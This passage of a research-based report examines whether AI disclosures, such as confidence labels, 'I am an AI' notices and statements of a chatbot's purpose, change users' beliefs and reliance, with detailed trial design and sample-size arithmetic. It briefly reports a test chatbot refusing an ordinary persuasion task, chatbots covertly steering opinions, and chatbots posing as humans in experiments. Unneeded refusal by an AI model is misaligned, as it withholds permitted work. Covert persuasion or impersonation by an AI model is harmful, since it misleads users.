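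The cards stayed on screen for at least five seconds, and participants had to rate how important each one was and write a short reflection. The disclaimer group did none of this, so the drop in trust may be due as much to the forced attention as to the cards' content. The cards reduced trust most among people who did worse on a short test of AI knowledge, and who had trusted AI more when there was no warning. This is the pattern one would hope for, but the researchers could not show that the new level of trust was closer to the truth, because they did not measure how accurate people thought the answers were, and people's confidence in their decisions does not show how well they decide.

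Labels on single answers have also had little effect when people could not check them. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed 5,151 US users of AI one chatbot answer each, on gardening, mathematics or medicine. On a five-point accuracy scale, people rated right answers 3.78 on average and wrong answers 3.63. Some answers carried a label showing high or low confidence, such as "85%" or "30%", which the researchers had assigned regardless of whether the answer was right. Answers labelled high confidence averaged 3.77 and those labelled low averaged 3.62. The arbitrary label therefore changed ratings by about 0.15 points, as did whether the answer was right.

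One reason may be that people didn't agree on what the label meant. In eight interviews by Warren and colleagues, people took "85% confidence" to mean the chance that the answer was right, the share of the answer that was accurate, or its faithfulness to a source. One person thought high confidence meant that the AI had already checked its work, so she took a label meant to prompt checking as a reason not to check.

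People also can't be relied on to learn an AI's accuracy from using it. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss reasoning questions with an assistant that argued for an assigned answer. When people learned the correct answer after each conversation, an assistant that had always been right went on to persuade them 67% of the time, and one that had always been wrong persuaded them 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% for the assistant that had been right and 48% for the one that had been wrong, which the researchers treat as no real difference. So disclosing an error rate can tell users something they would not learn on their own. A test of such a disclosure should either withhold feedback or give it both to people who see the disclosure and to people who don't, because otherwise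 people may learn the error rate from the feedback instead of the disclosure.

### Acting as if someone were there

In other experiments, people behaved in ways that didn't fit what they knew. A 2000 review by Clifford Nass and Youngme Moon describes an experiment in which a computer tutored people and then asked them how well it had done. They rated it higher than other participants did when a second computer asked or when they answered on paper. This looked like politeness, since people often soften a judgment when they give it face to face, but participants denied that they would ever be polite to a machine.

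*Knowledge cues to human origins facilitate self-disclosure during interactions with chatbots* (Warren-Smith, Laban and colleagues, 2025) found a similar mismatch in what people confide. According to Dolan (*Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human*, 2025), 22 adults talked to two chatbots that followed the same script. The researchers introduced one as "Chatbot D12" and the other as "Sam", a human research assistant. People wrote more to Sam, found the conversation more comforting and rated Sam as more capable of feeling and acting. But Laban says almost everyone knew Sam was a chatbot too.

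The results were mixed. People rated D12 as slightly friendlier and used more emotional language with it, but trusted the two about equally. The study had only 22 participants, so some of these differences could be due to chance. If the main finding holds, it has at least four possible explanations.

Nass and Moon favoured habit as the explanation for people's politeness to computers. People have spent their lives answering politely when something addresses them in words, and they do the same with a computer without thinking. If this is right, their behaviour is not evidence of what they believe. A second explanation is that people hold beliefs at two levels, as in Peters's in-between belief, and their quick reactions contradict what they sincerely say. A third is that they are playing make-believe about Sam.

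The last is doubt. Dolan also writes that most participants "suspected", rather than knew, that both were chatbots. Someone who sees a one-in-five chance that a human will read her answers has good reason to write more carefully and perhaps at greater length.

Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by changing the situation and checking whether people still share more with Sam. The tests in the table are proposals. Different explanations may be true of different people.

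| Explanation | Test | Result if the explanation is right |
|---|---|---|
| Habit | Ask people to pause before each reply and name who or what will receive it | The extra sharing shrinks, and it grows when people are distracted |
| Two levels of belief | Record quick reactions in other situations, such as hesitating before insulting Sam | The reactions go together and persist even after people have stopped to think |
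| Play | Ask people to stop pretending, and pay them for correct predictions about Sam | They stop easily, and their predictions are those of someone who knows it is a program |
| Doubt | Ask straight after the chat how likely it is that Sam is human, with a reward for accuracy | People who answer 0% share no more with Sam than with D12 |

If people were in doubt, a clearer identity disclosure should change how they behave. If they were acting from habit, they may keep thanking and confiding in a chatbot after a disclosure they fully believe, so their behaviour would not be evidence that the disclosure had failed.

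Behaviour can also stay the same because a change in belief gives people no reason to act differently. Suppose checking an answer costs a user 10 pence of her time and relying on a wrong one costs her £1. She should check if she thinks the chance of an error is above 10%. A warning that lowers her estimate of the assistant's accuracy from 95% to 80% should make her start checking. If it lowers the estimate from 80% to 70%, she should check both before and after, and a researcher who recorded only whether she checked would conclude that the warning had done nothing. Varying the cost of checking would reveal the change. At 25 pence, she should check only if her estimate is below 75%, so the drop from 80% to 70% should make her start checking.

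## Designing an experiment that can show a change, or its absence

A hypothetical company that runs a companion app holds a trial to find out whether the notice "I am an AI and do not have feelings" changes what its users believe. After using the app, people answer the main question, "How likely is it, from 0 to 100%, that the chatbot really has experiences that feel good or bad to it?" As a measure of behaviour, the company also counts the messages people send after saying goodbye, because some may stay to avoid hurting the chatbot.

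Because the notice treats a disputed question as settled, the company states in advance that it assumes the chatbot feels nothing and will count answers of 10% or lower as meeting its target. It also lists beliefs the notice should not change, such as the true belief that the chatbot can recall earlier conversations.

### Who sees what

The control arm should see a message of the same length about something else. If it saw no message, any difference between the arms could come from the interruption rather than the words. In *Transparency about a Robot's Lack of Human Psychological Capacities* (van Straten, Peter and colleagues, 2020), an experimenter interrupted children's conversations with a robot 14 times, either to explain what the robot lacked (512 words in total) or to talk about other things (514 words). A dull control message is safer, because some children in this study who played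 football got excited when the experimenter mentioned it, which may have made them feel closer to the robot.

In the app, the control message could be "I am an AI and work on most phones", which has nine words, like the real notice. Users in both arms would then be told that they are talking to an AI, so the trial would test only the claim about feelings. The control keeps the identity disclosure because laws such as New York's don't let a company withhold it from users of a live app, and because nearly everyone already knows they are talking to an AI. Only a test outside the live app could include a third arm with no message, which would show the effect of adding the whole notice.

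The company should choose at random who sees which message, because users who chose to open a notice might already have had doubts about the chatbot's feelings. It should randomise accounts rather than visits, so that nobody sees both messages, and remove careless participants beforehand. Before assigning anyone to an arm, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr turned away 109 people who failed checks on their attention or effort, so these exclusions could not make the arms differ.

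### Asking before as well as after

The company can ask the main question once, after people have seen the message, or twice, before and after. Asking twice shows how much each person's answer changed, but the first question may make people think about the subject or stick to their first answer.

In *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications* (2025), Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler tested this trade-off in six political experiments with 13,163 US adults. They randomly chose which people would give their opinions beforehand. Asking first made the measured effects about 20% smaller on average, but it roughly halved the standard errors, which describe how much an estimate varies by chance. When they simulated a trial with about 400 people and a true effect of d = 0.2, the trial detected the effect 89% of the time with the early question and 52%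 without it.

They still prefer asking only afterwards when the subject is very sensitive, or when a large trial is meant to measure the exact size of a strong effect. Another concern with the companion app is that many users may never have wondered whether a chatbot has feelings until they were asked in a survey, whereas most people have been asked about foreign aid or poverty.

A reasonable compromise is to ask several days earlier, among other questions about the app, and to skip the early question for a randomly chosen quarter of users. If the notice seems to have a very different effect on that quarter, the early question is probably interfering, though a group that small would reveal only a large difference. Jordan and colleagues found that the amount of other material between the two questions hardly mattered within a short survey, but they did not test gaps of days.

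### The conversation and the speaker

A transcript is cheap to use and shows everyone the same conversation. But the company wants to know about people who feel that the chatbot is talking to them, and a live chat is closer to that experience than reading a transcript as an onlooker.

A live chatbot can also spoil the comparison. If a user in the control arm asks whether it has feelings and it answers no, she has received the disclosure that the trial was meant to withhold. The chatbot might also contradict the notice by telling a user who has just read it, "I missed you." The company should put such questions to the chatbot many times before the trial, and search the conversations afterwards to see how often either problem occurred. When Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested their chatbot in advance, it refused five times out of ten to argue for one policy, so they reworded the policy. They also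 withheld each participant's arm from the chatbot's server, so the chatbot could not treat the arms differently.

The choice of speaker matters too. Van Straten and colleagues had the experimenter describe the robot's limits because they expected her to be more credible than the robot. They also thought a robot describing itself would seem self-aware, and they wanted the children to stop believing that it was. A chatbot that says "I do not have feelings" has the same problem. A company statement that "This chatbot does not have feelings" avoids it, but users may think the company is just protecting itself.

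The company could test both speakers, each with a matching control message. This design needs about 500 people in total to detect an overall effect of d = 0.25 for the notice, no more than a trial with one speaker. Showing that the notice's effect differs by 0.25 between the speakers takes about 500 people in each of the four groups, or 2,000 in total. A company that can't recruit that many should pick one speaker.

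### One showing or many

Showing a notice once is the simplest design to test, but users of a companion app will see it repeatedly and may stop reading it. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr warn that their disclosure might weaken with repetition, but they did not test this. Their participants also had to keep the card on screen for at least ten seconds, probably longer than most people would look at a notice in an app. A notice that works under those conditions might therefore still fail in ordinary use, though one that doesn't is unlikely to do better as a banner.

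The company therefore shows the message at the start of every session for two weeks. It asks the main question at the end of the two weeks and again a month later. A separate random group answers after the first session, so the company can tell whether repetition adds anything without asking everyone an extra time. If one person in five doesn't reply to the last survey, the company has to start with 313 people in each arm to end up with 250.

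### Registering the plan

Before recruiting anyone, the company should put a dated plan in a public register, stating the main question, the number of people, the reasons for excluding anyone and the smallest effect that would matter. If the notice does nothing, a company that measures ten unrelated outcomes still has about a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of finding at least one "significant" effect at the 5% level. Without a registered plan, it could then present that outcome as the one it had meant to test from the start.

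The plan should also list the background facts, such as age or earlier answers, that the analysis will adjust for. Borm, Fransen and Lemmens warn in *A simple sample size formula for analysis of covariance* (2007) that choosing these after seeing the data can produce spurious results. The company can still run other analyses if it labels them as exploratory.

### Answers that please the researcher

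People who guess what a researcher hopes to find may answer accordingly, which is called a demand effect. Evidence on the size of these effects is mixed. *A meta-analysis of the impact and heterogeneity of explicit demand characteristics* combined 52 studies in which researchers deliberately hinted at what they hoped to find, and found that the hints shifted answers by 0.21 standard deviations on average. In *Demand effects in survey experiments*, however, Mummolo and Peterson repeated five experiments with over 12,000 participants. Telling randomly chosen participants what the researchers expected did not change the results, and even paying people to confirm the expectation did not consistently change them. *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments* (2025) likewise found that people who were told the hypothesis believed it was the hypothesis but did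 not act or answer differently.

*How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, a recent review by de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026), concludes that good design is normally enough to deal with these effects. But a disclosure trial is an awkward case because the notice itself contains the answer the company seems to want. If answers to the main question have a standard deviation of 20 points, a demand effect of 0.21 standard deviations would be about 4 points, nearly as large as the 5-point change the company hopes to detect.

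The company can estimate how much of a change is due to demand. *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand* (2018) proposes creating demand on purpose. Here the researchers would tell one extra group that they expect high answers and another that they expect low ones. If these hints moved answers by only 2 points, demand alone would be unlikely to explain a 5-point difference between the main arms. Across 11 standard tasks, the limits estimated this way averaged 0.13 standard deviations, or 2.6 points on the company's scale. Questions about capacities that the notice didn't mention also help, as they do with rating scales. van Straten and colleagues measured anthropomorphism on two scales. The items on one closely matched what the experimenter had told the children, so they used the other to check that the children weren't just repeating her words.

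### Questions that teach the answer

The main question should come first, followed by questions about related capacities, then about what the notice means, and finally the recall check. A recall question such as "Do you remember a message saying that the chatbot has no feelings?" is harmless at the end of the survey. Before the main question, it would remind participants who saw the notice and reveal its content to those who didn't.

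van Straten and colleagues left their recall check until last for the same reason. They asked every child about statements from both versions of the conversation, in an order that spared children from having to say three times in a row that they didn't remember something.

A late recall check misses people who noticed the message but have since forgotten it. An early one counts too many people, because almost anyone can repeat a notice ten seconds after seeing it. At the end of Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, 79.1% of the people who had read the chatbot's instructions to persuade them remembered doing so. The company should compare everyone in the two arms, including those who forgot.

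### Beliefs with little room to change

If most people in the control arm already hold the target belief, even a perfect notice can change little. Researchers call this a ceiling effect. In the British experiment, 98% of participants who saw no label knew they were talking to an AI. A label that informed half of the remaining 2% would raise the figure to 99%, and a trial would need about 2,300 people per arm to detect that.

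On the question about feelings, the answers may bunch at the bottom of the scale instead. If 60% of users already answer 0% and the notice lowers everyone else's answer by 10 points, the overall average falls by only 4 points. A small pilot would show this bunching before the company paid for the full trial.

The company could then recruit only people who gave 20% or more in the early survey. Some of them would answer lower the second time even without the notice, because unusually high answers are partly due to chance, but this would happen in both arms. The result would apply only to users whose first answers were fairly high, and they may be the people the notice is for.

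### Tone and dropout

"I do not have feelings" sounds colder than "I work on most phones". If the notice makes people like the chatbot less, they may rate it lower on everything. The company can write each message in both a friendly and a flat tone, and check whether the notice has a similar effect in both. Adjusting the results afterwards for how much people like the chatbot is a poor substitute, because the notice may have changed how much they like it.

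A trial can also show an effect when nobody has changed their mind, because some people drop out. Suppose each arm has 250 people, half of whom put the chance that the chatbot has feelings at 50% and half at 10%. The average in each arm is 30%, with a standard deviation of 20 points. If the notice upsets 50 of the 125 people in its arm who answered 50%, and they stop using the app, the average among those who remain is 25%. The trial then shows a five-point fall, or d = 0.25.

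The early question would let the company see who left and so detect this problem. The company should report the dropout in each arm and repeat the analysis using the leavers' early answers in place of their missing later ones. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr lost 6.3% of the control arm and about 8% of each of the other arms, a difference that could easily be chance. Dropout is usually a bigger concern in trials that last for weeks.

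### How many people to recruit

A trial has 80% power if it would detect an effect of the specified size 80% of the time. For two arms of equal size and the usual 5% significance level, the number of people in each arm is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

where 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the power. The company wants to detect a change of 5 points. With a standard deviation of 20 points, d is 5/20, or 0.25, and n is 2 × 7.85 / 0.0625, or about 250. In simulations by Borm and colleagues, the formula came out slightly too low, and one more person per arm corrected it.

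The version in *Sixteen S-Squared Over D-Squared* (Lehr, 1992) is easier to remember. It multiplies the squared standard deviation by 16 and divides by the squared difference. Here that is 16 × 400 / 25, or 256 per arm. The number rises quickly as the effect shrinks. Van Straten and colleagues planned for an effect twice as large, 0.5, and needed only 64 children per arm.

Asking the question early reduces the number of people the trial needs, if the analysis adjusts for their first answers. Borm and colleagues show that the company can multiply that number by 1 − r², where r is the correlation between the early and late answers. With a correlation of 0.6, the multiplier is 0.64, so the trial needs about 160 people per arm instead of 250.

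Subtracting each person's first answer from the second is less efficient. The multiplier is then 2 − 2r, or 0.8, so about 200 people are needed. If the correlation is below 0.5, subtraction requires more people than ignoring the first answer.

### Showing that a notice makes no meaningful difference

Suppose the company tests only 50 people per arm, and the notice arm averages 2 points lower, a difference that is not statistically significant. This result would not show that the notice has no effect, because the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 9.9 points to a rise of 5.9, a range that includes a large effect in the intended direction. A trial of this size would miss a true 5-point effect about three times out of four.

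*Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) reports that researchers commonly make the mistake of claiming "no effect" because a result was non-significant. The phrase appeared in 108 articles in one psychology journal, and nearly all of them based the claim on such a result.

No trial can show that an effect is exactly zero, but an equivalence test can show that it is smaller than a limit fixed in advance. If the company decides that changes under 3 points don't matter, the limits are −3 and +3, or a d of 0.15 either way. It then runs two tests, one to rule out a fall of 3 points or more and one to rule out a rise of 3 points or more. For a difference D between the arms, with standard error SE, the test statistics are

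t(lower) = (D + 3) / SE and t(upper) = (D − 3) / SE

In a large trial, the first test statistic must be above about 1.645 and the second below about −1.645. This is the same as requiring the whole 90% confidence interval to lie between −3 and +3. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each test allows a 5% error on one side.

An ordinary test and an equivalence test together have four possible outcomes. The table gives an invented example of each, with a standard deviation of 20 points and no early question.

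| People per arm | Difference | 95% interval (does it exclude 0?) | 90% interval (is it within ±3?) | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | −5.0 | −8.5 to −1.5 (yes) | −7.9 to −2.1 (no) | The notice lowered answers, perhaps by enough to matter |
| 760 | −0.8 | −2.8 to 1.2 (no) | −2.5 to 0.9 (yes) | Any effect is too small to matter |
| 3,000 | −1.5 | −2.5 to −0.5 (yes) | −2.3 to −0.7 (yes) | The notice lowered answers, but by too little to matter |
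| 50 | −2.0 | −9.9 to 5.9 (no) | −8.6 to 4.6 (no) | Inconclusive |

The number of people needed for an equivalence test at 80% power, if the true effect is zero, is

n = 2 × (1.645 + 1.282)² / Δ²

where Δ is the limit in standard deviations. The 1.282 replaces 0.84 because the trial could fail at either limit, which splits the 20% risk of failure in two. With a limit of 0.15, n is 2 × 8.57 / 0.0225, or about 760 per arm. An early answer that correlates at 0.6 with the final one reduces this to about 490.

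| Aim, at 80% power | After only | With an early answer (r = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| Detect an effect of 5 points (d = 0.25) | about 250 per arm | about 160 per arm |
| Show that any effect is under 3 points (d = 0.15) | about 760 per arm | about 490 per arm |
| Show that any effect is under 2 points (d = 0.10) | about 1,710 per arm | about 1,100 per arm |

If asking early shrinks measured effects by 20%, as Jordan and colleagues found, a true effect of 0.18 would be measured as 0.144 and seem to fall within the limit. The company could allow for this by tightening the limit to 0.12, but the trial would then need about 760 people per arm again, which would cancel the saving in the last column. With the tighter limit, asking early would reduce the number of people needed only if the correlation were above 0.6.

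These figures also assume that the notice has no effect. If it lowers answers by 1 point, which is too little to matter, the company needs about 1,240 people per arm without an early question. *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses*, a textbook chapter, advises researchers not to assume a true effect of zero if they have good reason to expect a small one, because a trial planned that way is more likely to be inconclusive.

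Demand effects are a bigger threat here than in a search for a large effect. *The Effect of Experimenter Demand on Inference* reports that strong hints did not remove or reverse real differences in its experiments but did create some false ones in larger online samples. A false difference of 2.6 points would use up most of the company's 3-point margin.

The choice of limit can decide the result. A company that wants to drop the notice could set a limit of 10 points and easily "show" that the notice makes no meaningful difference. The company should explain why 3 points is too small to matter and report the limit alongside the conclusion. Lakens suggests that researchers with no better basis use the smallest effect they have the resources to detect, but that depends more on their budget than on users. One alternative is to ask people in a pilot whether their view of the chatbot has changed,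 then measure how far the answers moved among those who noticed a small change.

Reporting the interval lets readers apply their own limit. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr set theirs at 3.7 points for the effect of the AI label on persuasion, and their 90% interval ran from −1.97 to 2.08. A reader who thinks even a 2.5-point effect would matter can still accept that the label made no meaningful difference.

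### From results to a better notice

The combination of recall, belief and behaviour suggests what the company should change. In the table, "no change" means the answers passed an equivalence test.

| Pattern | What the company would see | What to try next |
|---|---|---|
| Already believed | Most of the control arm is on target without the notice | Use the space for something users don't know, or show the notice only to users who believe otherwise |
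| Recalled but not believed | People remember and can explain the notice, but there is no change in their answers about feelings | Give a reason to believe it, try another speaker, and stop the chatbot from contradicting it; a larger banner is unlikely to help |
| Believed but not used | Answers about feelings fall, but people send as many messages after saying goodbye as before | Ask why they stay, and change how the chatbot responds to a goodbye rather than rewording the notice |
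| Overshoot | People also stop believing that the chatbot can recall earlier conversations | Narrow the claim and add what the chatbot can do, then test the new wording on both beliefs |

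## What experiments with adults have found

Experiments with adults have produced several of these patterns. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's AI label, for example, stated what people already believed. People responded differently when the notice also disclosed the chatbot's goal.

### Disclosing what the chatbot is for

In that British experiment, average support for a policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100 with no label, by 13.1 with the AI label, and by 6.3 when the card also stated that the chatbot "is instructed to change your opinion".

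The researchers presented the chatbot as outreach from a campaign promoting the policy, and also asked what people thought of the chatbot and the campaign. Each figure in the table is a difference between groups, adjusted for how much people supported the policy at the start.

| Outcome | Effect of adding the AI label | Effect of adding the purpose to the label |
|---|---|---|
| Support for the policy (0–100) | +0.1 | −6.8 |
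| Warmth towards the chatbot (0–100) | +1.4 | −5.0 |
| Awareness that it was trying to persuade them (1–7) | −0.14 | +0.71 |
| Feeling that it tried to manipulate them (1–7) | +0.05 | +0.62 |
| Arguing against it in their heads (1–7) | +0.15 | +0.49 |
| Anger (1–7) | +0.02 | +0.13 |
| Finding the campaign's methods acceptable (1–7) | −0.05 | −0.34 |
| Wanting the campaign to face penalties (1–7) | −0.04 | +0.35 |

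None of the differences in the middle column is statistically significant. All of those in the last column are, except the one for anger.

A purpose disclosure is meant to make users believe that the chatbot is trying to change their minds. People who read the disclosure averaged about 5.2 on the seven-point awareness scale, compared with about 4.6 in the control group. The control average was not far above the midpoint, so this belief had room to grow, unlike the belief about identity.

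That rise is weak evidence by itself, because the statements on the scale nearly repeat the card. The chat messages are stronger evidence. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr searched them for phrases such as "I disagree" and "not convinced". Of the people who had read the purpose, 15.5% used at least one such phrase, compared with 7.5% of those who saw only the label and 7.1% of the control arm. People who knew the purpose also stayed in the conversation slightly longer than the control arm, so they didn't resist persuasion by leaving early. The experiment can't rule out that some of them reported a smaller change of mind because they didn't want to look gullible.

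About a fifth of the people who read the purpose didn't recall it later. To estimate the effect on those who did, the researchers divided the average effect (6.66 points in this analysis) by the difference in recall between the two groups that saw a card (0.777), which gives 8.6 points. This calculation assumes that the disclosure had no effect on people who forgot it. If some of them stayed wary anyway, 8.6 is too high.

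The chatbot still moved opinion by 6.3 points when its purpose was disclosed. People who know that someone is trying to persuade them can still find the facts convincing, so the remaining shift doesn't show that the disclosure failed. A smaller shift isn't always better, either. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr point out that governments might use such chatbots to inform people, and a disclosure could also make the public more resistant to accurate information.

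The last two rows of the table suggest that few campaigns would volunteer this disclosure, since it damaged the campaign's reputation as well as its results. A campaign could also misstate its purpose, so the researchers argue that such disclosures should be binding and open to audit. Their experiment may not predict the full effect in a real campaign, because participants had to complete two rounds of chat, while someone at home can close the window after learning the chatbot's purpose.

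Another experiment found that a warning about one model can affect how people see AI in general. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that people in its stronger treatment group rated the chatbot as less persuasive (d = −0.31) and trusted AI chatbots in general slightly less (d = −0.10). A researcher testing a purpose disclosure should therefore also ask about other chatbots, in case the disclosure makes people suspicious of systems it does not describe.

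### When it matters that the speaker is an AI

Participants in the British experiment already knew that the messages came from an AI, so it couldn't show what happens when people learn this from a label. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) tested a case in which many participants didn't already know, in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*. They showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message, with factual errors corrected, about one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told one group that an expert AI model had written the message and another that a human policy expert had, and they told a third group nothing about the author.

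Without a label, 31% of people thought an AI had written the message and 39% thought a human had. With the AI label, 94.6% thought an AI had, but the label made no clear difference to persuasion. The messages raised support by nearly 10 points on average, and the label changed that by an estimated 0.1 points (95% interval −1.7 to 2.0).

People believed the disclosure but did not use it, which seems reasonable here, since an accurate argument about college sports is no worse because an AI wrote it. The result might not hold for every label, since this one called the AI an "expert", which may have offset any distrust. It also reflects attitudes in 2024. Still, it fits a large body of earlier work. *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* summarises a meta-analysis by Huang and Wang of 121 randomised experiments with 53,977 people. AI and human communicators did not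 differ in their influence on perceptions, attitudes or behaviour, though AI had less influence on what people said they intended to do.

Researchers disagree about whether the same is true when a chatbot argues against a belief that someone already holds. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o debate 955 people about a conspiracy theory or another poorly supported idea that each had said they believed. The researchers told some people they were talking to an AI and others that it was an "expert". Confidence fell by about 10 points out of 100 for conspiracy theories and 5 for other beliefs, with no significant difference between the two groups.

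The word "expert" only implied a human. In their final comments, 45% of that group clearly described a human, 21% suspected an AI, and the rest wrote too little to tell which. The result did not change when the researchers left out those who suspected an AI. Boissin told Dolan (2025), in *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies*, that source effects might still matter in other settings.

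Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, recruited people in the United States and Britain who had negative attitudes towards the COVID-19 vaccine. Two of the three groups debated a chatbot running on Claude Sonnet 4 about a COVID-19 conspiracy theory they believed. The researchers told one of these groups that the chatbot was an AI and the other that it was a person, such as a journalist in training. They made the human identity believable with delays and occasional spelling mistakes. Confidence in the conspiracy theory fell by 7 points among people who thought they were debating an AI and by 13 points among those who thought they were debating a human. It rose by less than a point in the control group, which chatted about the fire department.

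The gap of 6 points is probably too large, because the researchers removed 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, leaving about 180 in that group. People who see through a deception may also be harder to persuade. If the confidence of those 87 had fallen by 7 points, as it did among people who knew they were talking to an AI, the average fall in the human group would have been about 11 points and the gap about 4. To close the gap entirely, the 87 would have had to become about 5 points more confident in the conspiracy theory, so the exclusions probably don't explain the whole gap.

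Ballot and colleagues suggest that people pay more attention to the source when their own health is at stake, and that the public has become warier of AI since the earlier experiment. Participants did rate the supposed human as more neutral than the AI. But they gave these ratings after the debate, and those who had just changed their minds may have decided as a result that their opponent was fair. The replies may also have seemed more natural coming from a human, since the researchers had the chatbot write in a less polite, more human style in both groups. An experiment that varied the topic while keeping the date and reply style the same could show whether health is the reason.

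Both debate experiments compared an AI with a supposed human, rather than a notice with no notice. If the health result holds up, an identity disclosure could halve a chatbot's influence on a user who would otherwise take it for a person. It would have much less effect on users like those in the British experiment, almost none of whom made that mistake.

An AI label also has more effect when the content's value as evidence depends on how it was made. A picture of a flooded street is good evidence of a flood only if it is a real photograph, whereas readers can judge a policy argument on its merits. *Labeling AI-generated media online* found in two experiments that labels on social media posts with AI-generated images lowered belief in the images' implied claims by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations.

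### An early test with a customer-service chatbot

*Understanding users' responses to disclosed vs. undisclosed customer service chatbots* (van der Goot, Koubayová and van Reijmersdal, 2024) reports an experiment run in June 2021, before the release of ChatGPT, when more people needed to be told that they were talking to a machine. The 194 participants, mostly American, complained about a cold pizza to a scripted chatbot called Sara. It introduced itself to one group as "a chatbot" from the delivery company and gave the other group only its name and the company's.

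That disclosure was easy to miss. Only 24% of the people shown it picked the correct greeting afterwards, and 55% chose the version without the word "chatbot". Even so, 14% of the people shown the disclosure thought Sara was human, compared with 26.6% of those not shown it.

The paper concludes that the disclosure didn't make people more aware that Sara was a machine, because the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.072). That conclusion is too strong, because the test covered three answers at once ("human", "not human" and "I do not know"). Comparing only the shares who answered "human" gives a difference of 12.6 points, with a 95% interval from about 1 to 24. This comparison is weaker evidence because it was chosen after seeing the results, but it doesn't support a finding of no effect. The experiment is better read as inconclusive, with weak evidence that one easily missed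 word helped some people realize Sara was a machine.

Ratings of how humanlike, friendly and present Sara seemed were nearly the same in both groups. Van der Goot and colleagues had also interviewed eight people, who cared mainly that Sara was pleasant and gave them a refund. One said that "she still helped me, even though it's a machine". Others found the disclosure useful because, once they knew that Sara was a chatbot, they stopped bothering with polite or complicated sentences.

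In a 2019 field experiment by Luo and colleagues, bots sold products by voice. Purchases fell by 79.7% when the bot disclosed at the start that it was a machine, because customers then saw it as less knowledgeable and less empathetic. This effect is far larger than any in the recent persuasion experiments. One likely reason is that people in 2019 usually assumed a voice belonged to a person. As voice systems become harder to distinguish from people, identity disclosures may matter more on the phone than in a chat window, which people already associate with AI.

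### Changing what mental capacities people see in AI

Statements about an AI's mind are harder to test, and some of the most useful evidence comes from videos about language models in general. Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, randomly assigned 470 US adults to watch one of three videos or none. One video explained how a model produces text. Another presented models as tools and described the tasks they suit. The third presented them as possible companions with intentions of their own. All three lasted less than five minutes and shared a narrator, an introduction and a conclusion.

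Everyone then rated, from 1 to 7, how much they thought language models had each of 40 mental capacities. The researchers used factor analysis to sort the capacities into three groups.

| Kind of capacity | After the companion video | In the other three groups |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive, such as remembering and reasoning | 5.00 | 4.47 |
| Emotional, such as having intentions and being self-aware | 2.15 | 1.62 |
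| Physiological, such as feeling tired | 1.14 | 1.12 |

The companion video raised cognitive and emotional ratings by about half a point each. The difference remained when the researchers left out the five capacities that the video had mentioned, so viewers must have drawn some conclusions beyond what they had heard.

The machine and tool videos didn't lower the ratings. Ratings of emotional capacities could have fallen by at most 0.62 points, because the other groups averaged 1.62 on a scale that starts at 1. Those groups averaged 4.47 for cognitive capacities, so the bottom of the scale doesn't explain why those ratings didn't fall. Perhaps people thought that a system can reason and remember however its machinery works, or perhaps they used these words for what it does rather than for an inner life. The researchers didn't run an equivalence test, so a small drop remains possible.

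These results suggest that a short message can raise mind attribution more easily than it can lower it. They don't show that a direct denial of feelings would fail, because the machine video explained how models produce text rather than stating that they feel nothing. A viewer could understand that explanation and still wonder whether a model has feelings.

The videos also had effects that a test of mental capacities alone would have missed. People who watched any video were more confident in their ratings than people who watched none (4.95 versus 4.47 out of 7), which may be undesirable if the aim is for users to be uncertain about AI feelings. People who watched the tool video trusted models' answers more than those who watched the companion video (4.77 versus 4.31). Comșa describes a similar pattern in the advice-taking experiment by Colombatto and colleagues, in which people who attributed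 more consciousness to an AI tended to follow its advice less. A disclosure that persuades users that a chatbot has no feelings might therefore lead some of them to rely on its answers more, and a company should check for that.

### From beliefs about the mind to reliance on the answers

In August 2025, nine months after the first study, Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with 604 people. The companion video again raised ratings, this time of ten capacities. Average ratings of cognitive capacities fell from 5.58 to 5.22 between the two studies, although the videos had not changed.

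This time, participants also answered eight difficult factual questions with help from a fictional AI called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Half of the right answers and half of the wrong ones contained a contradiction. For example, Theta said that people can dive at a sunken city, then added that the authorities have banned diving there.

Overall, people gave the same answer as Theta about 75% of the time, whichever video they watched. The videos affected agreement only when Theta contradicted itself. Across all groups, agreement fell from 85% for consistent answers to 62% for contradictory ones. Among people who watched the machine video, it fell from 87% to 57%.

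Thinking of the AI as a machine apparently made people more alert to visible faults, though it hadn't changed their views of its mental capacities. Theta's contradictory answers were as likely to be right as its consistent ones, so this extra caution wouldn't by itself have helped people choose the right answer. In ordinary use, a contradiction is probably a better sign that an answer is wrong, which would make the same caution more useful.

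Using Theta also seemed to affect beliefs. The researchers randomly varied whether people rated the capacities before or after the questions. Among those who had watched the companion video, people who had already used Theta rated its cognitive capacities at 5.41 on average, compared with 5.83 for those who had not. In the tool group, the averages were 4.79 and 5.33. There was no clear difference across all four groups together, so these results need repeating. If they hold, a few minutes with an unreliable assistant can lower people's opinion of its abilities, while an explanation of how it works does not. A company could show new users some real mistakes instead of only telling them that the assistant makes them.

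### What makes a reply sound conscious

A chatbot's own replies can also suggest a mind. Comșa describes a small Korean study by Kang and colleagues (2026), who asked people to read samples of chatbot conversations and judge how likely the chatbot was to be conscious. They looked at eight features of the replies:

- reflection on its own thinking
- emotionality
- expressions of a subjective point of view
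- empathy
- logical reasoning
- knowledge
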